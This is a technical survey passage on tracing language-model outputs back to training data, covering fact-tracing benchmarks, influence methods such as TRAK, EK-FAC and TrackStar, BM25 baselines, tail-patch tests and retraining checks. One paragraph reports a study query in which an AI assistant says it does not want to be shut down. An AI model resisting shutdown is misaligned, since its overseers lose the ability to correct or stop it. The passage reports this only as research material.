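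A test closer to practice used OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 on the full dataset raised its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. Kowal and colleagues found that the vector filter, the simplest method, gave the best overall results, while Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest selections. The differences between methods are small here, since even the full dataset raised the evil rating by less than two points out of 100.

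## Tracing a stated fact to its training documents

Fact tracing looks for the training documents behind a statement that a language model makes, such as "Mishal Husain works for the BBC". To test retrieval without judging relevance by hand, researchers treat the training documents that state the fact as the correct answers. But when they deleted those documents and retrained, the models still reproduced most of the facts.

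### The FTRACE-TREX benchmark

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced FTRACE-TREX, the first quantitative benchmark for this task, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. Its training data comes from TREx, a collection of sentences from encyclopedia summaries annotated with the facts they state. They made about 1.56 million training examples by hiding the subject or object of a fact in a sentence, then fine-tuned the multilingual language model mT5 (580 million parameters) to fill the gaps. The queries are short sentences such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". Each query is labelled with all the training examples that state the same fact, an average of 83 when versions of one sentence with different gaps are counted separately.

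mT5 had already read Wikipedia during pretraining, so it may have learned some of the facts there. Akyürek and colleagues therefore tested only "novel facts", for which the right answer was not among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning but came first afterwards. To save computation, they ranked a small candidate set for each query. It contained all the labelled examples, BM25's top 100 matches, 100 examples with the same answer as the query and 100 random ones. BM25 gets its exact score this way, while the other methods can only gain, because they face fewer wrong documents than in the full training set.

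The measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked labelled example, averaged over the queries. If those ranks are 1, 2 and 10 for three queries, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Only the highest-ranked labelled example counts, so a method can get full marks for a query by ranking one of 83 labelled examples first.

BM25 had an MRR of 0.78 without tuning. TracIn, with cosine-normalised gradients and the best choice of layers, reached 0.49 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 0.62 with pretraining checkpoints. Representation similarity reached 0.64 with the fine-tuned model. A rule that accepts every example with the query's answer scored 0.15, so both model-based methods did more than match answers.

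### Why BM25 came first

Shared words explain much of BM25's lead. A sentence that states where Mishal Husain works nearly always contains her name, and few other sentences do. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall on this benchmark dropped sharply when a program paraphrased the queries. The model-based scores also seem to have relied on vocabulary, since TracIn and representation similarity both worked best on the word-embedding layer, although TracIn's gradients for that layer also reflect context.

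Akyürek and colleagues' other explanation is saturation. If the model has nearly learned a fact before fine-tuning, it has little left to learn from the labelled examples, so their gradients are small. Limiting the test to novel facts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a fact can count as novel even if the model already ranked the right answer fourth.

To control for both, they made a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, with random facts about invented entities. Each entity has several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation has two wordings, so a query often shares few words with its labelled examples. On this dataset, TracIn had an MRR of 1.00, compared with 0.996 for representation similarity and 0.88 for BM25. Nearly all of TracIn's top ten matches were labelled examples, compared with about half of BM25's. These results show that gradients can identify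 the source of a new fact, but the candidate sets again favoured the model-based methods, so it is unclear whether gradients could find the source among three million examples.

On the first dataset, TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining than with those from fine-tuning, although by design the model learned the novel facts during fine-tuning. This result doesn't fit a causal reading, because gradients computed before fine-tuning can't capture the training steps in which the model learned those facts. A method can therefore get a high MRR without measuring what fine-tuning did.

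### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

Park and colleagues ran TRAK on FTRACE-TREX with a smaller, 300-million-parameter version of mT5. TRAK's MRR was 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. They attribute TracIn's lower score than in the 2022 study to the different model. The heavy tuning in the 2022 study may be another reason, since removing cosine normalisation there lowered TracIn's score by up to 33 points.

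They then tested whether the labelled examples had taught the model the facts. They chose 50 novel facts and made three reduced training sets. The first left out the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, the second left out the 500 that BM25 ranked highest for each fact, and the third left out all the labelled examples. They fine-tuned the pretrained mT5 model on each set in eight separate runs.

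| Removed examples | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top matches | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top matches | 18,146 | 10% |
| Labelled examples | 10,780 | 12% |

Without a single labelled example, the models still answered 88% of the queries correctly. The pretrained model had answered none of them, so fine-tuning on other sentences was enough. Park and colleagues suggest three explanations:

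- The annotations may have missed some sentences that state the facts.
- The model may combine facts. If it learns that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, it can name the country with the largest pyramid, but neither sentence counts as a labelled example.
- The model may learn a pattern. A sentence that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" can help it call a person from Korea "Korean".

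Pretraining suggests a fourth. The model had read Wikipedia, so fine-tuning may have helped it to produce facts that it already partly knew.

Park and colleagues use "fact tracing" to mean finding documents that support a statement, and "behavior tracing" to mean finding documents that caused the model to make it. Fact tracing is enough for a reader who wants to check a claim, and an ordinary search engine can do it without access to the model. Stopping a model from making a false claim requires behavior tracing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar difference in pretraining data, where influential examples can make a type of answer more likely without stating the fact.

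The removal test is strong evidence that TRAK finds influential examples that BM25 misses, because almost the same number of examples were removed for each method. The comparison with the labelled examples is less even, since two thirds more examples were removed for TRAK. Park and colleagues also assumed that a model retrained on all the data would answer all 50 queries correctly. If retraining with a new random seed changes some answers, part of each fall in accuracy comes from the seed and not from the removed examples.

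The false names that Jiao and colleagues planted make the source of a fact less ambiguous. A model is unlikely to have learned these errors during pretraining, so supporting documents and influential documents should overlap more than they do in FTRACE-TREX. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each name and retrained the model. It gave the false answers less often when attribution methods had ranked the examples than when the baselines had.

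### The CATT benchmark

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, go further and use only invented facts. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT, fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using LoRA. It has two tasks:

- In function bindings, each fact says that a made-up function always returns the same made-up value, for example that f2 returns v2 for every number. Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, such as tutorials and test files. The query is "The output of f2(67) is", a wording that no document about f2 contains.
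- In routing rules, each fact says how a depot sorts one kind of object. A suitcase with a red strap might go to the Birch queue and any other suitcase to Cedar, whatever its other properties. The query describes an object by a noun that the documents don't use, such as "valise".

The benchmark varies the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. For the functions, it can also add one distractor per document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2", that copies the query's wording and answer but describes another function.

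The score is the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks in its top N. These results cover 50 facts and are averaged over three training runs, except for BM25, which doesn't depend on the model. Random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

| Task and method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
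| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Functions, BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, TRAK | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| With distractors, BM25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Routing rules, TRAK | n/a | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Routing rules, EK-FAC | n/a | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
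| Routing rules, BM25 | n/a | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BM25 does well because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own set of property words. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a shortcut that future datasets should remove. BM25 was also by far the fastest, taking a few seconds on an ordinary processor. TRAK took under three hours for 5,000 documents and 200 queries on one data-centre graphics processor. Computing EK-FAC and the gradient products together took about 39 hours, including separate scores for each token.

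Yu and colleagues conclude that repetition and distractors make attribution harder. The evidence on distractors is clear for these two methods, but the effect of repetition is harder to isolate because, without distractors, training always ran for about 1,000 steps. The model therefore saw each document 200 times when N was 1 and four times when N was 50. TRAK's collapse also depends on its settings. At N = 50, it scored 0.07 when it compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers and 0.51 when it used about 127,000. The number of facts can matter too. With ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's score for the functions fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100.

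A method can score low on this test and still estimate influence well, since removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact may change nothing. A distractor may also affect the model's answer to the query, because it trains the model to give the right answer after nearly the same words. The labels still show which documents contain the fact, which helps when looking for its source.

### How the evidence gets lost among a document's tokens

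A CATT document has about 240 tokens, but only a few state the answer. The usual document score averages the contributions of all the tokens, so a large amount of noise can obscure the relevant ones. Yu and colleagues call this dilution.

The low-loss penalty makes the problem worse, because a model that has learned a fact predicts its answer with confidence. If the model gives the answer token a probability p of 0.99 and an incidental word 0.2, the cross-entropy factors 1 − p are 0.01 and 0.8, so the incidental word counts 80 times as much. The negative log-odds has no such factor, and its gradient with respect to the model's raw outputs has a length between 1 and about 1.4, however confident the model is.

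An invented example shows how the two problems combine. A document has 200 tokens, two of which state the answer with p = 0.99. Before multiplying by 1 − p, each of these two contributes 10 to the score. The other 198 tokens have p = 0.2 and contribute random amounts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A second document has 200 of these random tokens and doesn't state the answer. The table compares the first document's average lead in total score with the typical random variation in one document's total.

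| Score | Average lead | Random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.2 | 11 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten tokens | 0 | 1.4 |
| Negative log-odds, all tokens | 20 | 14 |
| Negative log-odds, top ten tokens | 17 | 1.7 |

Keeping only the top ten tokens doesn't help with cross-entropy here, because the two answer tokens score only 0.1 each, too low to reach the top ten. With the negative log-odds, the answer tokens rank at the top, and discarding the other tokens removes most of the noise.

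The CATT results follow this pattern for GradDot, but less closely for EK-FAC. Each cell is the average score over the values of N, excluding N = 1 for the routing rules.

| Method and score | Functions | With distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDot, cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GradDot, cross-entropy, top ten | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| GradDot, negative log-odds, all tokens | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
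| GradDot, negative log-odds, top ten | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy, top ten | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds, top ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Together, the two changes raised the average scores of six methods that normally use cross-entropy. The smallest gain was 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and the largest was 72 (GradDot), averaged over all three settings and different numbers of facts. However, TrackStar still scored only 0.13 with distractors, and no gradient method came close to BM25 on the routing rules.

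The changes also move the top scores to more sensible tokens. With cross-entropy, the highest-scoring tokens in one routing document were the names of items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the negative log-odds, the highest-scoring tokens were the words for the outcome, and the document ranked 12th.

With distractors, part of the failure comes from document length rather than dilution. A distractor has only about 12 tokens, so averaging divides its total by a much smaller number than for a real document. When Yu and colleagues summed the negative log-odds scores instead of averaging them, without selecting tokens, GradDot rose from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC from 0.18 to 0.99. Keeping the top ten tokens also removes the distractors' advantage from being short, because every document then has the same number of terms.

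TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but it multiplies each training example's score by 1 minus the model's average probability for its tokens. When distractors were present, this factor was below 0.01 for the memorised documents and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, so TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query. Without the factor, TRAK's score at N = 1 rose from 0.01 to 0.85, but its score at N = 50 stayed at 0.00.

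Replacing the loss changes what the score estimates. The model was trained on cross-entropy, so an influence function needs the gradient of that loss to predict the effect of removing a document. But a token that ends training with a probability of 0.99 had a much lower probability while the model was learning the fact, and the final cross-entropy gradient misses what the token contributed then. We can only tell whether the new score is better at finding influential documents by retraining the model.

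### Repeating the removal test

Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the FTRACE-TREX removal test, again with the smaller mT5 and 50 novel facts. They removed the same number of training examples for every method, then retrained eight times for each gradient-based selection and three times for BM25 and the labelled examples. They measured each fall against models retrained on all the data. The table shows the results of removing 11,522 examples, less than 1% of the training set. Its last column covers other novel facts with the same relation, such as other people's employers.

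| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy, points | Share of labelled examples removed | Fall on related facts, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 8 | 13% | 4 |
| TRAK, negative log-odds | 40 | 24% | 12 |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 30 | 17% | 11 |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds | 44 | 27% | 15 |
| GradDot, cross-entropy | 7 | 8% | 3 |
| GradDot, negative log-odds | 22 | 17% | 8 |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% | 2 |
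| All labelled examples | 9 | 100% | 1 |

The standard errors are between 1 and 5 points, so the negative log-odds clearly helped all three gradient methods. For TRAK, this version is the original without the factor 1 − p. Keeping only the top ten tokens added little, raising EK-FAC to 46 points and GradDot to 23. The retraining results therefore support the change of loss, but token selection has so far made a large difference only on CATT.

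The new test confirms that stating a fact is different from teaching it to the model. Removing BM25's selection did about a third as much damage as removing EK-FAC's, even though BM25's contained three quarters of the labelled examples and EK-FAC's only about a quarter. Removing the examples that gradient methods ranked highest also made the model worse at related facts (last column), so some of those examples probably taught it how to answer a type of question, which may explain the difference. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most 4 points.

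#### Why TRAK's baseline fell from 34% to 8%

In its original form, TRAK did far worse here than in the 2023 test. Yu and colleagues list four differences in the set-up:

- They used one trained model, while Park and colleagues averaged ten.
- They computed the gradients only for the words of the answer, leaving out formatting tokens that occur in every example.
- They compared accuracy with that of models retrained on all the data, which answered about 86% of the queries correctly, instead of assuming 100%.
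- They removed 11,522 examples instead of 17,914.

The different reference point can explain only part of the gap. Measured from 100%, the new fall of 8 points would have been about 22, which is 14 points larger. Measuring the 2023 fall from a model retrained on all the data would probably reduce it by less than 14 points, because accuracy in that test was still 90% after BM25's matches were removed, and a model retrained on all the data should do at least as well. The smaller number of removals is also unlikely to explain the gap, since the fall was 9 points after 2,000 removals, 10 after 5,000 and 8 after 11,522.

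Using a single model is the most likely reason, given how much averaging over models improved TRAK on image classifiers, but no experiment separates its effect from that of the change in tokens. The rise from 8 to 40 points therefore shows how much the negative log-odds improves TRAK with one model, the usual case for large language models. The gain could be much smaller for a ten-model average.

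Removing the same factor had the opposite effect on images, lowering TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2. The two experiments used different tests as well as different data, so they don't show whether the factor hurts on text in general or only when the goal is to find the most influential documents.

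## Reliability on pretraining corpora

Retraining tests for fine-tuning data can start every run from the same pretrained model, but tests for pretraining data have to repeat the pretraining. Training 100 models on random halves of a corpus, as many LDS tests do, would take about 50 times as much compute as training the original model. Scoring the documents also takes a lot of compute, since Grosse and colleagues point out that computing a gradient for every sequence in the corpus takes as much as pretraining, which costs millions of dollars for a large model.

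Researchers therefore use weaker checks. They compare the scores with a target such as the PBRF, read the highest-ranked documents, or count how many contain something labelled in advance. They can also train the finished model briefly on those documents and see whether the query becomes more probable. A few groups retrain from scratch, but only with small models.

### Searching part of the corpus

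One way Grosse and colleagues reduced the search was to pick 10,000 candidate sequences per query with a word search, a variant of BM25, and compute influence scores only for those. The word search can miss documents that make the same point in different words. If two queries have different top documents, the difference may also come from the word search rather than from influence.

The second approach is to scan a random part of the corpus and compare each training gradient with many queries at once. Only a handful of full query gradients fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues apply the curvature correction to each query's gradient matrices and then replace each matrix with a rank-32 approximation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the approximation has 64,000 numbers instead of a million, so hundreds of queries fit. On their largest model, the scores were almost the same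 as those from full query gradients.

They used the distribution of scores in a random sample to estimate how much of the corpus to scan. For most queries, about 5 million random sequences should contain ten that are as influential as the top ten from the word search. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens.

How gradients are stored can matter more than this suggests. Sindlinger and colleagues scored the same sentences with rank-32 query gradients and with compressed training gradients, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.20 to 0.75. The comparison used just 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern and doesn't show which approximation caused the disagreement. The share of relevant sentences in the top ten differed much less, staying within 6 percentage points of the best version.

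### EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image network with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its influence scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), using small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model. For each query, it correlated the predicted effects of 500 training examples with the effects computed from the PBRF. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than gradient dot products. The language model test used only five queries, and the PBRF itself had to be approximated with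 a long run of the Adam optimiser.

This is good evidence that EK-FAC solves the influence equations well enough, but the PBRF can differ greatly from the result of retraining. Grosse and colleagues say they didn't test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They also didn't repeat the check on the three larger models, and for the largest ones they simplified the curvature approximation further to save memory.

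Another simplification was to score only the weights of the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, on a language model with about 1.6 million scored parameters, this faster version kept most of EK-FAC's accuracy, with the score falling from 0.612 to 0.523.

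#### What the top sequences had in common

The main finding is that the top sequences become more abstract as models grow. In one query, an AI assistant says it does not want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary by the company where many of the researchers worked, gives a similar example for a maths problem. The smallest model's top sequence shares only the word "clip" with the problem, while the largest model's top sequence explains how to solve a similar one.

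Grosse and colleagues also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish. The ten English sequences that had ranked highest for the original query influenced the translations too, much more strongly in larger models. BM25 could not have found this link, because the translations share almost no words with the English sequences.

However, a sequence had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. Reversing the order reduced the influence to nearly zero, whereas BM25 gives both orders the same score. The influence's sensitivity to order is plausible for a model that learns to predict later words from earlier ones.

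These observations make the scores plausible but don't show that the sequences caused the responses. Comparing hidden activations also finds documents on the same theme, yet in retraining tests by Sun and colleagues, this similarity was almost useless for predicting the effect of instruction data. Grosse and colleagues also selected the examples they published. Some high-ranking sequences looked irrelevant and got their scores from a handful of tokens, so they marked these as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked sequence without this problem. They don't know whether the omitted sequences are errors or real influences.

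#### How far influence spreads

A list of ten documents can account for only a small part of a response. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences (100,000 in a scan of 10 million) supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

Influence here is the change in the log-probability of the whole response when training includes one more copy of a sequence. A value of 0.1 means the extra copy makes the response about 11% more likely. Values above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence had a value above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. Most responses therefore seem to come from many sequences together, so deleting the few most influential ones would probably change little, even if the ranking were perfect.

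### Facts and reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) asked whether models use different documents for reasoning than for facts. They scored documents from a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The queries were factual questions and three kinds of simple maths problem.

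Each factual question had a mostly separate set of influential documents, whereas a document that was influential for one maths problem often had a similar influence on other problems of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents for the maths problems showed a procedure, such as applying a formula or writing code to get the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers.

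Problems of one kind also tend to share a format, and this alone can give a document similar scores for all of them. But a shared format would not by itself explain why so many of the documents contain procedures, so their contents are important evidence. The factual results also show that influence rankings are a poor way to find sources. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same work as finding supporting documents in the top 500 for only 30 to 55% of the factual questions.

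### The tail-patch test

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues tested far more queries and searched a whole corpus. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, which contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and used TrackStar to score every passage. The queries were 5,415 facts, each written as a prompt and an answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

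They introduced the tail-patch test to measure influence without repeating the pretraining. It works as follows:

1. Take the final model and keep its pretraining settings.
2. Train it for one step on a single top-ranked passage.
3. Measure the change in the probability of the query's answer.
4. Restore the model, repeat this for each of the top ten passages, and average the changes over passages and queries.

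The table gives results for the largest model. "Found" is the share of facts supported by at least one of the top ten passages. The first two columns come from a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with labelled facts, and the last two from a search of C4. Gecko is a separate text-embedding model.

| Ranking | Wikipedia, found | Wikipedia, tail-patch | C4, found | C4, tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
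| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% | n/a | n/a |
| Gradients, dot product | 11.4% | +0.35% | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradients, cosine | 35.8% | +0.65% | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Labelled sentences | n/a | +0.52% | n/a | n/a |

BM25 and Gecko are much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the answer more. On C4, the mean reciprocal rank of the first supporting passage was 0.687 for BM25 and 0.338 for TrackStar. A language model judged whether the C4 passages supported the facts. A manual check found that 13% of the passages it accepted didn't support the fact and 11% of those it rejected did. Errors of that size can't explain the gap between BM25 and TrackStar.

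Most of TrackStar's advantage over the dot product comes from normalisation. On the Wikipedia sentences, adding the curvature correction to the cosine raised the tail-patch score from 0.65% to 0.85%. Adding the optimiser's correction then raised it to 0.87%, and including the queries in the curvature matrix raised it to 0.90%. On C4, where both gradient baselines already included the optimiser's correction, the curvature matrix raised the score only from 1.95% to 2.11%.

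Small candidate sets can make a method look more reliable than it is on a full corpus. When Chang and colleagues ranked about 300 distractors per fact, as in the early fact-tracing tests, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 when they ranked all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the failure mainly to the lack of normalisation and to TRAK's choice of output, which they computed for each passage as a whole instead of for each token.

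#### Documents that help without stating the fact

Many of TrackStar's top passages support a guess at the fact but don't state it. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one name. For a query about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage stated only that he was born in Amsterdam. For rarer people, the top passages often matched just a first name, which can hint at a nationality.

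Other matches were noise. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top passages was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times. Each repetition adds to the passage's gradient, so a passage only weakly related to the model's answer can get a high score.

Tracing wrong answers to their sources also exposed errors in the benchmark. For 28.5% of 1,592 facts that the largest model got wrong, the top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the benchmark expected "comedian".

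TrackStar found supporting passages more often for larger models and later in pretraining. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact. But even for their largest model, TrackStar's passages had a larger effect than the labelled sentences.

#### What a tail-patch score measures

One step of plain gradient descent on a passage z lowers the query's loss by about η g(q)ᵀg(z), as in TracIn, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss. The tail-patch test therefore measures nearly the same quantity that a gradient product estimates, which gives gradient methods an advantage over BM25 on this test.

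By this reasoning, the plain dot product should do best, yet it does far worse than the cosine. Chang and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that normalisation removes noise. Compression could be one source of that noise. With 65,536 numbers per gradient, a single random projection estimates the dot product with a typical error of 0.4% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. If an unrelated passage has a gradient 100 times as long as that of a relevant passage with a cosine of 0.1, the typical error in the unrelated passage's score is about four times the relevant passage's true score. Among 365 million passages, such errors could push many unrelated ones to the top of the ranking.

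The test also measures how more training affects the finished model, which can differ from what a passage contributed during pretraining. Because of saturation, BM25's passages may have been important earlier despite their low scores. The Wikipedia sentences didn't come from the model's training corpus, so that half of the table shows only what the model could learn from them.

Retraining experiments give some independent support for the main result. Park and colleagues, and later Yu and colleagues, retrained mT5 after deleting some of its fine-tuning data. Removing the sentences that state a fact did less damage than removing the examples that the better gradient methods ranked highest.

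### Checking tail-patch scores by retraining

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compared a tail-patch score with retraining from scratch. They also introduced DABGO, a method that trains on the query and measures the effect on the training examples. The influence formula justifies this reversal because the Hessian is symmetric, so g(q)ᵀH⁻¹g(z) stays the same when q and z are swapped.

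DABGO makes two copies of the trained model. It trains each for ten steps, one to make the generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. Both training runs use a curvature correction with a single number per parameter. The score of a training example is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. DABGO needs no gradients for the training examples, but each query requires two passes over the whole corpus, which is impractical for a large model.

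Berdoz and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-type model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and another on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. In their version of the tail-patch test, they take one training step on all the top examples together and measure the relative change in the text's probability, counting rises and falls alike. The table gives this change in percent for the top example and the top 20.

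| Examples chosen by | Wikipedia, 1 | Wikipedia, 20 | Books, 1 | Books, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

TrackStar does little better than random selection here, and BM25 beats it in every column, the opposite of the result on C4. Berdoz and colleagues departed from the C4 test by leaving the queries out of TrackStar's curvature matrix and using whole generated texts as queries. They also counted changes in both directions, which suits DABGO because it ranks examples by the absolute size of a change.

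For the retraining check, Berdoz and colleagues chose four texts generated by the book model, removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training examples for each, and trained new models from scratch. Removing DABGO's examples raised the loss on the texts more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. They take this as support for the tail-patch score, since DABGO also did best on that test when it used many examples.

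The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from four texts and a very small model. In a corpus of 2 million tokens, 100 examples make up about 0.6% of the training data, but they would be a negligible share of C4. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether tail-patch scores predict the effect of removing passages from a large corpus.

### Training with and without a grammatical pattern

Before testing the scores, Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish which part of the corpus had taught the model a grammatical pattern. For each pattern, they removed every sentence their filter recognised as containing it and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the queries the full model got right and the second model got wrong. A good method should rank the removed sentences near the top for these queries.

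Each grammar query is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Other queries use multiple-choice questions to test facts about pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, the sentences that contain both names are removed, along with those that contain only one of them if that name is not too common. A fact counts as learned only if the model chooses the right answer under all three wordings of the question.

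The grammar models were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. To study facts, Sindlinger and colleagues trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They scored samples of about 5 million sentences with K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, which is the cosine similarity between compressed gradients, without a curvature correction.

The next table gives the largest models' percent accuracy with and without the removed sentences. The last column gives the best influence method's top-ten precision, which is the share of its ten highest-ranked sentences that contain the pattern or both names.

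| Pattern or fact | Full data | Without it | Top-ten precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars") | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 |
| Wh-questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?") | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51 |
| Negative polarity ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore") | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51 |
| Binding reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 |
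| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8 | 15.1 | 35 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26 |

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, while TrackStar was best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. GradSim was consistently the weakest. Since all three methods normalise their gradients, this suggests that a curvature correction helps even after normalisation, which the fine-tuning benchmarks had left open. However, the evidence comes from a retrieval test, and the methods might rank differently on a test that removes their top sentences.

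BM25 reached 100% on reflexives, where a single word such as "himself" identifies the pattern. It was about as good as the best influence method on wh-questions and worse on the rest. Its result on facts is misleading because Sindlinger and colleagues rank sentences by the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one. With BM25, this subtraction cancels everything the two sentences share and leaves only the name that differs. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

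The subtraction also makes some of the influence results better than an engineer could expect in practice, because it needs a matching wrong answer, which a real query doesn't come with. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for existential "there", wh-questions and facts, but was not enough for reflexives and negative polarity.

#### Weak controls for facts

The filtering worked better for grammar than for facts. For three of the four patterns, accuracy fell to about chance or below, so the removed sentences mattered. For facts, accuracy fell by less than 4 points, which left only 52 usable facts in Common Corpus and 261 in Wikipedia.

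Some of these facts may depend on chance differences between training runs. The fall of 3.7 points on the 601 facts from Common Corpus is a net loss of about 22. Since 52 facts went from right to wrong, about 30 must have gone from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, stops the model from wrongly answering "Warsaw" to questions about other capitals. But the two models also saw their data in different orders, which could change answers in both directions. If so, some of the 52 facts never depended on the removed sentences, and a good influence method should not be expected to rank those sentences first.

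#### Indirect evidence

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the pattern without containing it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" can help because it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For negative polarity, the related sentences contained either a negation or a word like "anymore", but not both in the required construction.

Even the sentences that contained the pattern often used the same expression as the query. For negative polarity, about 30% of the matches used a different one, such as "ever" instead of "at all". That share was 11% for existential "there" and below 3% for the other two patterns.

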